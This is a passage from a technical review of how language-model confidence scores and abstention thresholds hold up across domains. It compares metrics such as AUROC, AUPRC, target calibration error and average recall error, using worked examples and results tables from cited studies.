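Results on long text conflict more directly. Srey and colleagues trained probes on short benchmark questions and applied them to individual factual claims in long passages about people, films, landmarks and other subjects. The probes often did about as well as methods that sample many answers, and about as well as probes trained on a limited number of labelled claims from the new setting. Stacey and colleagues found almost no transfer to long answers, but they scored each answer as a whole, and a single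 claim is much closer to the short answers Srey and colleagues trained on. The marking also matters here, as the PRR on long answers of the middle-layer probe trained on a range of other datasets rose from 0.03 to 0.14 when a language model was the judge.

### High AUROC and strict error limits

An estimator can rank answers well overall and still be useless to someone who can tolerate few mistakes. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) show this for semantic entropy in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*. They tested four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA, BioASQ and MedicalQA (an open-ended medical test). They compared semantic entropy, other entropy-based scores, a P(IK)-style linear probe that predicts correctness, and combinations of the probe with each entropy score.

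With Ministral-8B on BioASQ, semantic entropy had the highest AUROC of the seven scores, 0.811. But with any entropy-based score, the error rate fell below 15% only when the model abstained on nearly every question. Combining semantic entropy with the probe lowered AUROC to 0.791, but it allowed error rates below 15% with less abstention and improved excess AURC from 0.132 to 0.114.

The cause is a tie at the top of the ranking. Semantic entropy is zero when all ten sampled answers have the same meaning, and some models repeat a wrong answer ten times. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right, and 40 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones have zero entropy. If the other ten right answers have lower entropy than the other 40 wrong ones, AUROC is 0.88. But no threshold can separate the 50 answers with zero entropy, so the system must either return all of them, including the ten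 wrong ones, or refuse every question. If it returns only those 50 answers, its error rate is 20%. Returning the other ten right answers as well lowers the rate to 17%, the lowest it can reach.

A score that puts 20 right answers at the top and orders the remaining 80 answers at random has an AUROC of only 0.70, but a model using it can answer 20 questions without a mistake. AP would reflect some of this difference, but with correct answers as positives it would still average over the lower thresholds that a strict user would never choose.

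Phillips and colleagues propose target calibration error (TCE). They choose a target error rate between 5% and 30%, set the confidence threshold to meet it on one part of a dataset, and measure how far the error rate on another part is from the target. TCE is the average gap over all the targets. The confidence score with the highest AUROC also had the lowest TCE in only four of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. The tests used about 150 questions each, so some of the disagreement between the two measures is noise.

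The proposed remedy is less reliable than the paper's summary suggests. Phillips and colleagues write that adding the probe "generally improves" the results, which is fair for the weaker entropy scores. For semantic entropy, the strongest of them, adding the probe worsened TCE in seven of the 12 combinations and AUROC also in seven. By AUROC, it helped Qwen3-4B most and Llama-3.2-3B not at all. Each probe was tested on the same dataset it was trained on, which is the most favorable condition. The experiment shows that AUROC can be misleading at strict limits even when the domain stays the same.

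### Questions with several answers or none

*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) keeps the subject the same and changes the kind of question. Each of its 539 questions has three versions. One has a single right answer, another asks for any one of several right answers, and the third leaves out a detail that the model would need to ask about. The study tests 16 untrained confidence scores on five models, and counts a direct answer to an ambiguous question as wrong. These are AUROC values for GPT-4.1:

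| Confidence score | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, plus ambiguous questions | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.921 | 0.625 | 0.662 | 0.656 |
| Sequence probability | 0.722 | 0.629 | 0.729 | 0.701 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.731 | 0.620 | 0.715 | 0.699 |

Stated confidence performs far better than all 15 other scores on ordinary questions, but worse than both of the other scores in the table when the set includes all three kinds of question. For four of the five models, the score with the highest AUROC on ordinary questions was not the best on the full set.

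The two changes to the questions distort confidence scores in opposite directions. If a question has *N* equally good answers, a model that knows them all may give each a probability of 1/*N*, and its samples will disagree, so both kinds of score will be too low. When a question is ambiguous, the model usually settles on one reading and answers consistently, so its confidence is too high.

The AUROC of GPT-4.1's stated confidence fell to 0.662 because the ambiguous questions changed the mix of errors, not because stated confidence became worse at detecting ordinary mistakes. The model got 511 of the ordinary questions right and 28 wrong. It never asked for clarification, so its answers to the ambiguous questions all counted as wrong, raising the number of wrong answers from 28 to 567. These figures imply that stated confidence ranked right answers above ordinary mistakes 92% of the time and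 above answers to ambiguous questions about 65% of the time. For sequence probability, the rates were 72% and 73%. Webb and Ting warned about this kind of change in the mix of errors, which an AUROC for the whole set doesn't show.

The three smaller models were 6 to 8 percentage points more accurate on questions that allowed several answers, but AUROC fell for most of their confidence scores. A researcher who looked only at accuracy would have thought the system could handle those questions more easily.

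### Rankings by average precision, AUROC and accuracy

The appendix to *Entropy Alone is Insufficient* reports accuracy, AUROC and AUPRC on three datasets. Semantic entropy needs no training, so these figures show how the measures change across datasets when there is no trained probe that could fail on new data. AUPRC counts errors as positives, and the last column rescales it for the share of errors. All figures are averages over the four models.

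| Dataset | Base accuracy | AUROC | AUPRC | Rescaled AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.61 | 0.826 | 0.732 | 0.56 |
| BioASQ | 0.44 | 0.760 | 0.771 | 0.48 |
| MedicalQA | 0.21 | 0.702 | 0.880 | 0.44 |

On MedicalQA, AUROC falls but AUPRC rises. The models make more mistakes on the medical questions, which raises the AUPRC that a random ranking would get. After rescaling to correct for this, AUPRC falls too. The same reversal occurs with the other scores that Phillips and colleagues tested individually. All four have their highest AUPRC and lowest AUROC on MedicalQA. If correct answers were the positives, as in R-Tuning, the higher error rate would instead lower AUPRC and make the ranking on medical questions look worse than it is.

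Within one dataset the measures agree much better, as expected when the answers are the same. The best confidence score by AUROC differs from the best by AUPRC in six of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, but in those six the two scores differ by at most 0.026 in AUPRC, and the standard deviations are mostly between 0.03 and 0.06. Similarly, in *Why Don't You Know?*, the best estimator by AUROC differs from the best by PRR in only four of 20 combinations of model and question type. Base accuracy can't rank the estimators in these comparisons because it is the same for all of them.

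The metrics can still disagree widely. For Llama-3.2-3B, *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) reports an AUROC of 52.8% for BSDetector, barely above chance, and 60.6% for perplexity, a score based on average token probability. Their AUPRC values were almost the same, at 60.6% and 60.4%, and BSDetector had a slightly better AURC. BSDetector probably ranks well among its most confident answers and badly among the rest, which lowers AUROC more than AUPRC because AUROC counts every pair equally and AUPRC depends mostly on the top of the ranking. Someone who planned to answer only a small share of the questions would have little reason to prefer perplexity.

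Trained probes have been tested this way on new domains less often, and experimenters often report only one ranking measure. Yeats and colleagues report two for a related test, in which they trained probes on some types of function-calling error and tested them on others. When the probes were trained and tested on all types, most had an AUROC above 0.80 and an AUPRC more than 3.5 times the share of errors. On unfamiliar types, many had an AUROC above 0.75 and an AUPRC more than six times the share of errors. The probes therefore appear slightly worse on unfamiliar errors by AUROC but better by the AUPRC ratio. The ratio is less reliable for this comparison because its maximum depends on the share of errors, which varies with the model and the types of error in the test.

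## Experiments on carrying an abstention threshold to new domains

A deployed system abstains by comparing each confidence score with a fixed threshold. AP and AUROC use only the order of the scores, so neither can show whether a threshold chosen on one domain will work on another.

Suppose model C answers ten questions from its trained domain and ten from a new one. In both domains, its correct answers are at ranks 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, but every score in the new domain is 0.15 higher. The threshold is 0.65.

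| Domain | Scores of right answers | Scores of wrong answers | AP | AUROC | Accepted at 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.80, 0.78, 0.74, 0.70, 0.30 | 0.58, 0.56, 0.55, 0.53, 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 4 right, 0 wrong |
| New | 0.95, 0.93, 0.89, 0.85, 0.45 | 0.73, 0.71, 0.70, 0.68, 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 4 right, 5 wrong |

Base accuracy, AP and AUROC are the same on both domains, but selective accuracy falls from 100% to 44%. Raising the threshold to 0.80 would solve the problem, but finding that value would require labelled answers from the new domain.

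### Average recall error

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, measured how well thresholds carry over for 19 confidence scores, using Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini. They treated wrong answers as the positives, so recall here is the share of wrong answers that the system rejects. For each target recall *r*\*, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.001, they found the threshold that reached it on 500 calibration questions. They then applied that threshold to 1,000 test questions and measured the actual recall, *r*. Average recall error (ARE) is the mean gap over all the targets:

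$$\text{ARE}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal R|}\sum_{r^*\in\mathcal R}|r^*-r|$$

Scores range from 0 for a perfect transfer to 0.5 for the worst possible one. Model C scores close to 0.5 because a threshold that barely rejects its wrong answers on the trained domain rejects none of its wrong answers on the new domain.

These results are for Llama-3-8B, tested on TriviaQA with thresholds from three datasets. P(True) is the probability the model gives to "true" when asked whether its answer is correct. Eccentricity measures disagreement among sampled answers, and the attention score is computed from the model's attention matrices. LARS is a small trained network that takes the question, the answer and the token probabilities as input.

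| Confidence score | Threshold from TriviaQA | From Natural Questions | From GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.035 | 0.065 | 0.073 |
| Eccentricity | 0.040 | 0.037 | 0.069 |
| LARS | 0.035 | 0.117 | 0.130 |
| P(True) | 0.035 | 0.087 | 0.255 |
| Attention score | 0.027 | 0.027 | 0.261 |
| Stated confidence | 0.172 | 0.182 | 0.280 |

Semantic entropy and P(True) have the same error when the threshold comes from TriviaQA, but P(True)'s error is more than three times as large when the threshold comes from GSM8K's school mathematics. The attention score does best in the first two columns and second worst in the third. Results on familiar data, or even on another set of trivia questions, would therefore have been poor predictors of performance under the larger shift.

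Most of the in-domain errors may be sampling noise. With 150 wrong answers in the calibration set and 300 in the test set, chance alone would give an ARE of about 0.03. Stated confidence probably does worse because models tend to repeat a few round numbers, and no threshold can separate answers with the same score.

Bakman and colleagues name three scores that kept a low error throughout: semantic entropy, eccentricity and MARS, which weights each token's probability by its importance to the answer. They write that every other score exceeded 0.10 at least once, but a variant of eccentricity peaked at 0.098. With GPT-4o-mini, for 10 of 16 scores, thresholds set on Natural Questions did better on TriviaQA than thresholds set on TriviaQA itself. A likely reason is that the model gives few wrong answers on TriviaQA from which to set a threshold.

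### Good ranking without a portable threshold

The score with the best prediction rejection ratio (PRR), a measure of ranking, does not always have a threshold that carries over well to a new domain. With GPT-4o-mini, LARS had the highest PRR on both TriviaQA (0.77, against 0.74 for the best untrained score) and GSM8K (0.69 against 0.64). But it also had the largest ARE of any score, 0.289 when the threshold was moved from GSM8K to TriviaQA and 0.395 in the other direction. With Llama-3-8B, one of the two trained scores, LARS or a hidden-state classifier, had the best PRR, and both had mid-range AREs.

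LARS had trained on questions from all three datasets, so none of them was new to it. It could rank answers well within each dataset even while the scores of its wrong answers differed between datasets.

ARE depends only on those wrong answers. Let *U* be the uncertainty score of a randomly chosen wrong answer. As the target recall runs from 0 to 1, the average recall achieved equals the probability that a wrong test answer has a higher *U* than a wrong calibration answer, which gives

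$$\text{ARE}\ge\left|P(U_{\text{test}}>U_{\text{calibration}})-\tfrac12\right|$$

The two sides are equal if the threshold misses every target in the same direction. P(True)'s error of 0.255 would then mean that a wrong answer from one dataset scores higher than a wrong answer from the other about three quarters of the time.

This formula does not account for whether answers are correct. A score drawn at random would have an ARE near zero for any pair of datasets, although it would be useless for abstention. ARE should therefore be reported with a ranking measure.

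A high ARE doesn't always mean that users are worse off, either. Suppose half the answers on one domain have a confidence of 0.8 and half have 0.4, and these are the true chances of being right. A threshold of 0.6 rejects 75% of the wrong answers. On an easier domain, 90% of the answers have a confidence of 0.8 and 10% have 0.4, and these are again the true chances. The same threshold now rejects only 25% of the wrong answers. Recall is 50 points below its target, but the accepted answers are 80% accurate on both domains. A perfectly calibrated score can miss a recall target because the questions got easier or harder, which might be part of what happened to LARS.

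### Thresholds judged by accuracy and F1

Other experimenters choose the threshold that maximises a single score, so their results depend on which score they use. *HalluScan* (2026) uses F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, with wrong answers as positives. Answers were wrong on 93% of its scientific questions and 2.5% of its commonsense questions. Thresholds from domains with many errors reached an F1 of 0.82 to 0.85 on other such domains, but only 0.06 on commonsense questions. Rejecting every answer would score 0.96 on the scientific questions and 0.05 on the commonsense ones, so the error rates alone could produce most of that difference. The commonsense figure is also based on only five wrong answers out of 200.

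Balanced accuracy avoids this dependence by averaging the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, so chance is 50%. *Lowest Span Confidence* (2026) reports it for thresholds set on one dataset and applied to another, covering every ordered pair of four question-answering datasets. With four model families and two ways of marking answers, this makes 96 transfers per method. Semantic entropy averaged 64.5%, and the paper's own score, computed from the token probabilities of one response, averaged 69.3%. Averages for individual dataset pairs ranged from 62.4% to 75.1%. The choice of datasets therefore mattered more than the choice between those two scores, and the two or three pairs in most other experiments can't represent new domains in general.

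*Schroedinger's Threshold* (Opitz, 2024) compares AUROC with accuracy for 11 detectors of unfaithful text, meaning text that its source doesn't support. It tests them on nine datasets and sets the cut-off for each dataset using the other eight. ANLI had the best average AUROC (81.5%, compared with 80.7% for Q2), but Q2 had the best accuracy (75.0%, compared with 74.0% for ANLI).

On single datasets, AUROC and accuracy can differ sharply. On SummEval, a set of summaries, the detector FactCC had an AUROC of 75.9% but an accuracy of 18.4%. Two other detectors had almost the same accuracy, so all three probably gave nearly every summary the same, usually wrong, verdict. On another summary dataset, BLEU, which counts overlapping words, had an AUROC of 49.3% but an accuracy of 89.8%. Three more detectors also scored 89.8% there, presumably because they all gave the majority verdict every time.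 Accuracy at a transferred threshold can therefore reveal a bad cut-off that AUROC does not, but it can also be high for a detector that cannot tell good summaries from bad ones.

### Stating the threshold in the prompt

A probability of 0.75 should mean the same thing in trivia as in medicine, so a model that could estimate its own chance of being right and follow an instruction to answer only above 0.75 would not need a separate threshold for each domain. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, propose testing models this way, by stating the scoring rule in the prompt. They are mainly concerned that ordinary accuracy rewards guessing because it gives no credit for abstaining.

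In an earlier version, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*). A model with probability *p* of being right then expects to score

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for *t* = 0.75, but the formula gives 3.) The later version awards 1 for a right answer, *t* for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer, which leads to the same decisions. Both correspond to the penalty-based score described earlier, with *t* = 1 − *c*.

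Kalai and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA with four leading models of late 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four abstained more as *t* rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, each scored lower than it would have by abstaining on every question.

Kalai and colleagues also had each model answer twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. For GPT-5, this lowered plain accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42 when the prompt stated no rule, but raised the score from 0.18 to 0.30 under a stated rule with *t* = 0.5. An experimenter who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the change. They acknowledge that real users rarely state a threshold.

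Smaller open models hardly respond to the threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 checkpoints with 3 to 8 billion parameters, taken from three stages in the training of OLMo 2, OLMo 3, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3, on questions from TriviaQA and PopQA. At *t* = 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. Raising *t* from 0.5 to 0.9 should increase abstention, but abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points with that line and by 5.5 without it.

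A high abstention rate therefore doesn't show that a model is applying the threshold. On an average of 13.5% of questions, a model declined at one threshold but answered at a stricter one, which is inconsistent with any fixed estimate of its chance of being correct.

Model size may help, but the evidence is limited. In eight other open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, the same rise in *t* changed abstention by −0.6 to +4.8 points when the "I abstain" line was present. At *t* = 0.75, the larger OLMo 2 scored well above what it would have scored by always abstaining, even though changing the threshold barely affected it.

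Moon also trained OLMo 3 7B to follow stated thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The model then answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, a more lenient threshold that it hadn't seen in training. Putting "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question raised the share of questions it answered at 0.75 from 1% to about 93%.

### A recalibrated threshold moved between datasets

The alternative is to apply the threshold outside the model. Moon had each model answer every question, then obtained P(True) for the answer in a new conversation. Isotonic regression converted P(True) into an estimated chance that the answer was right. It does this by fitting a step function, which never falls as P(True) rises, to answers already marked right or wrong. The system returned an answer if the estimate exceeded *t*.

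In the table, the first three rows use labels from the same mixture of datasets as the test questions, but never the label of the question being tested. The last two rows use labels from one dataset and test on the other. The accuracies in those two rows are estimated from the published coverage and score. All figures are averages over the 12 checkpoints. The final column is the score under the later rule of Kalai and colleagues, minus the score for always abstaining.

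| Labels from | Tested on | *t* | Answered | Selective accuracy | Gain over always abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Both | 0.50 | 46% | 71% | +0.092 |
| Both | Both | 0.75 | 17% | 82% | +0.012 |
| Both | Both | 0.90 | 4% | 89% | +0.001 |
| TriviaQA | PopQA | 0.75 | 29% | about 52% | −0.066 |
| PopQA | TriviaQA | 0.75 | 11% | about 89% | +0.015 |

When a threshold meant to accept only answers with at least a 75% chance of being right was carried from TriviaQA to PopQA, about half of the answers it accepted were wrong. The system would have scored higher by refusing every question. It also scored 0.071 lower than the models did with the "I abstain" line, which needs no labels. The threshold carried from PopQA to TriviaQA was safe but too cautious.

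This failure came from the cut-off, not the ranking. A non-decreasing step function can give two answers the same score but can't reverse their order, so changing the source of the labels moved only the cut-off. The AUROC of P(True) on PopQA is the same whichever dataset supplied the labels.

Moon planned this transfer test after seeing the main results, and it covers one pair of datasets with 250 test questions from each. TriviaQA and PopQA differ in topic, difficulty and the popularity of their subjects, so the test can't show which difference moved the cut-off. All the models were small, and three checkpoints came from one training run, so they are not independent evidence.

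### What calibration measures add

Calibration error can reveal a shift in the scores that AUROC can't. When Moon compared models before and after training on preferences between answers, calibration error on multiple-choice questions rose by 0.06 to 0.13 in all four model families, while AUROC changed by less than 0.02. The models had become more confident without ranking their answers much differently. Temperature scaling, which softens all of a model's probabilities with one fitted constant, removed nearly all of the increase.

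If scores are calibrated on the new domain, a user can set the threshold at 0.75 and know that each accepted answer has at least a 75% chance of being right. Calibration on the old domain does not guarantee this. Suppose base accuracy falls from 0.6 to 0.3, while the score distribution for right answers and the one for wrong answers both stay the same. Then, as in the R-Tuning estimates, the odds of being right are multiplied at every score by *κ*, which here is (0.3/0.7)/(0.6/0.4) = 0.286.

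An answer with a calibrated score of 0.75 had 3 to 1 odds of being right on the old domain. On the new one its odds are 0.86 to 1, so it is right only 46% of the time. To keep the 75% guarantee, the user would have to raise the threshold to 0.91. That correction needs an estimate of base accuracy on the new domain, and it works only if the score distributions for correct and incorrect answers have stayed the same. Otherwise the user has to refit the relation between score and correctness.

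A low calibration error on a mixture of domains can also be misleading. If answers scored 0.75 are right 60% of the time on one domain and 90% of the time on another, and each domain supplies half of these answers, then 75% of the pooled answers are right. The calibration error measured on the pooled answers is zero, although the scores are off by 0.15 on each domain.

The loss in accuracy also depends on how the scores are recalibrated. Opitz compared isotonic regression, a single fitted cut-off and Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters. Removing datasets of the same type as the test set from the calibration data lowered average accuracy from 64.1% to 62.8% with isotonic regression and to 62.6% with the single cut-off. With Platt scaling it stayed at 64.0%. These differences are small, and the methods' flexibility doesn't explain them, because the single cut-off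 has fewer parameters than Platt scaling but lost the most accuracy.

Labelling new answers may take little work at moderate thresholds. For OLMo 3 7B at *t* = 0.75, Moon's external threshold scored −0.042 with 100 labelled answers, +0.023 with 200 and +0.036 with 2,540, where always abstaining scores 0. The labels came from TriviaQA, but half the test questions came from PopQA, so labels from the right domain might do better. At *t* = 0.9, the system scored slightly worse than always abstaining even with the full set of labels. Only about 3% of the training answers had an estimated chance of being correct above 0.9, so very few examples determine where a strict threshold is set.
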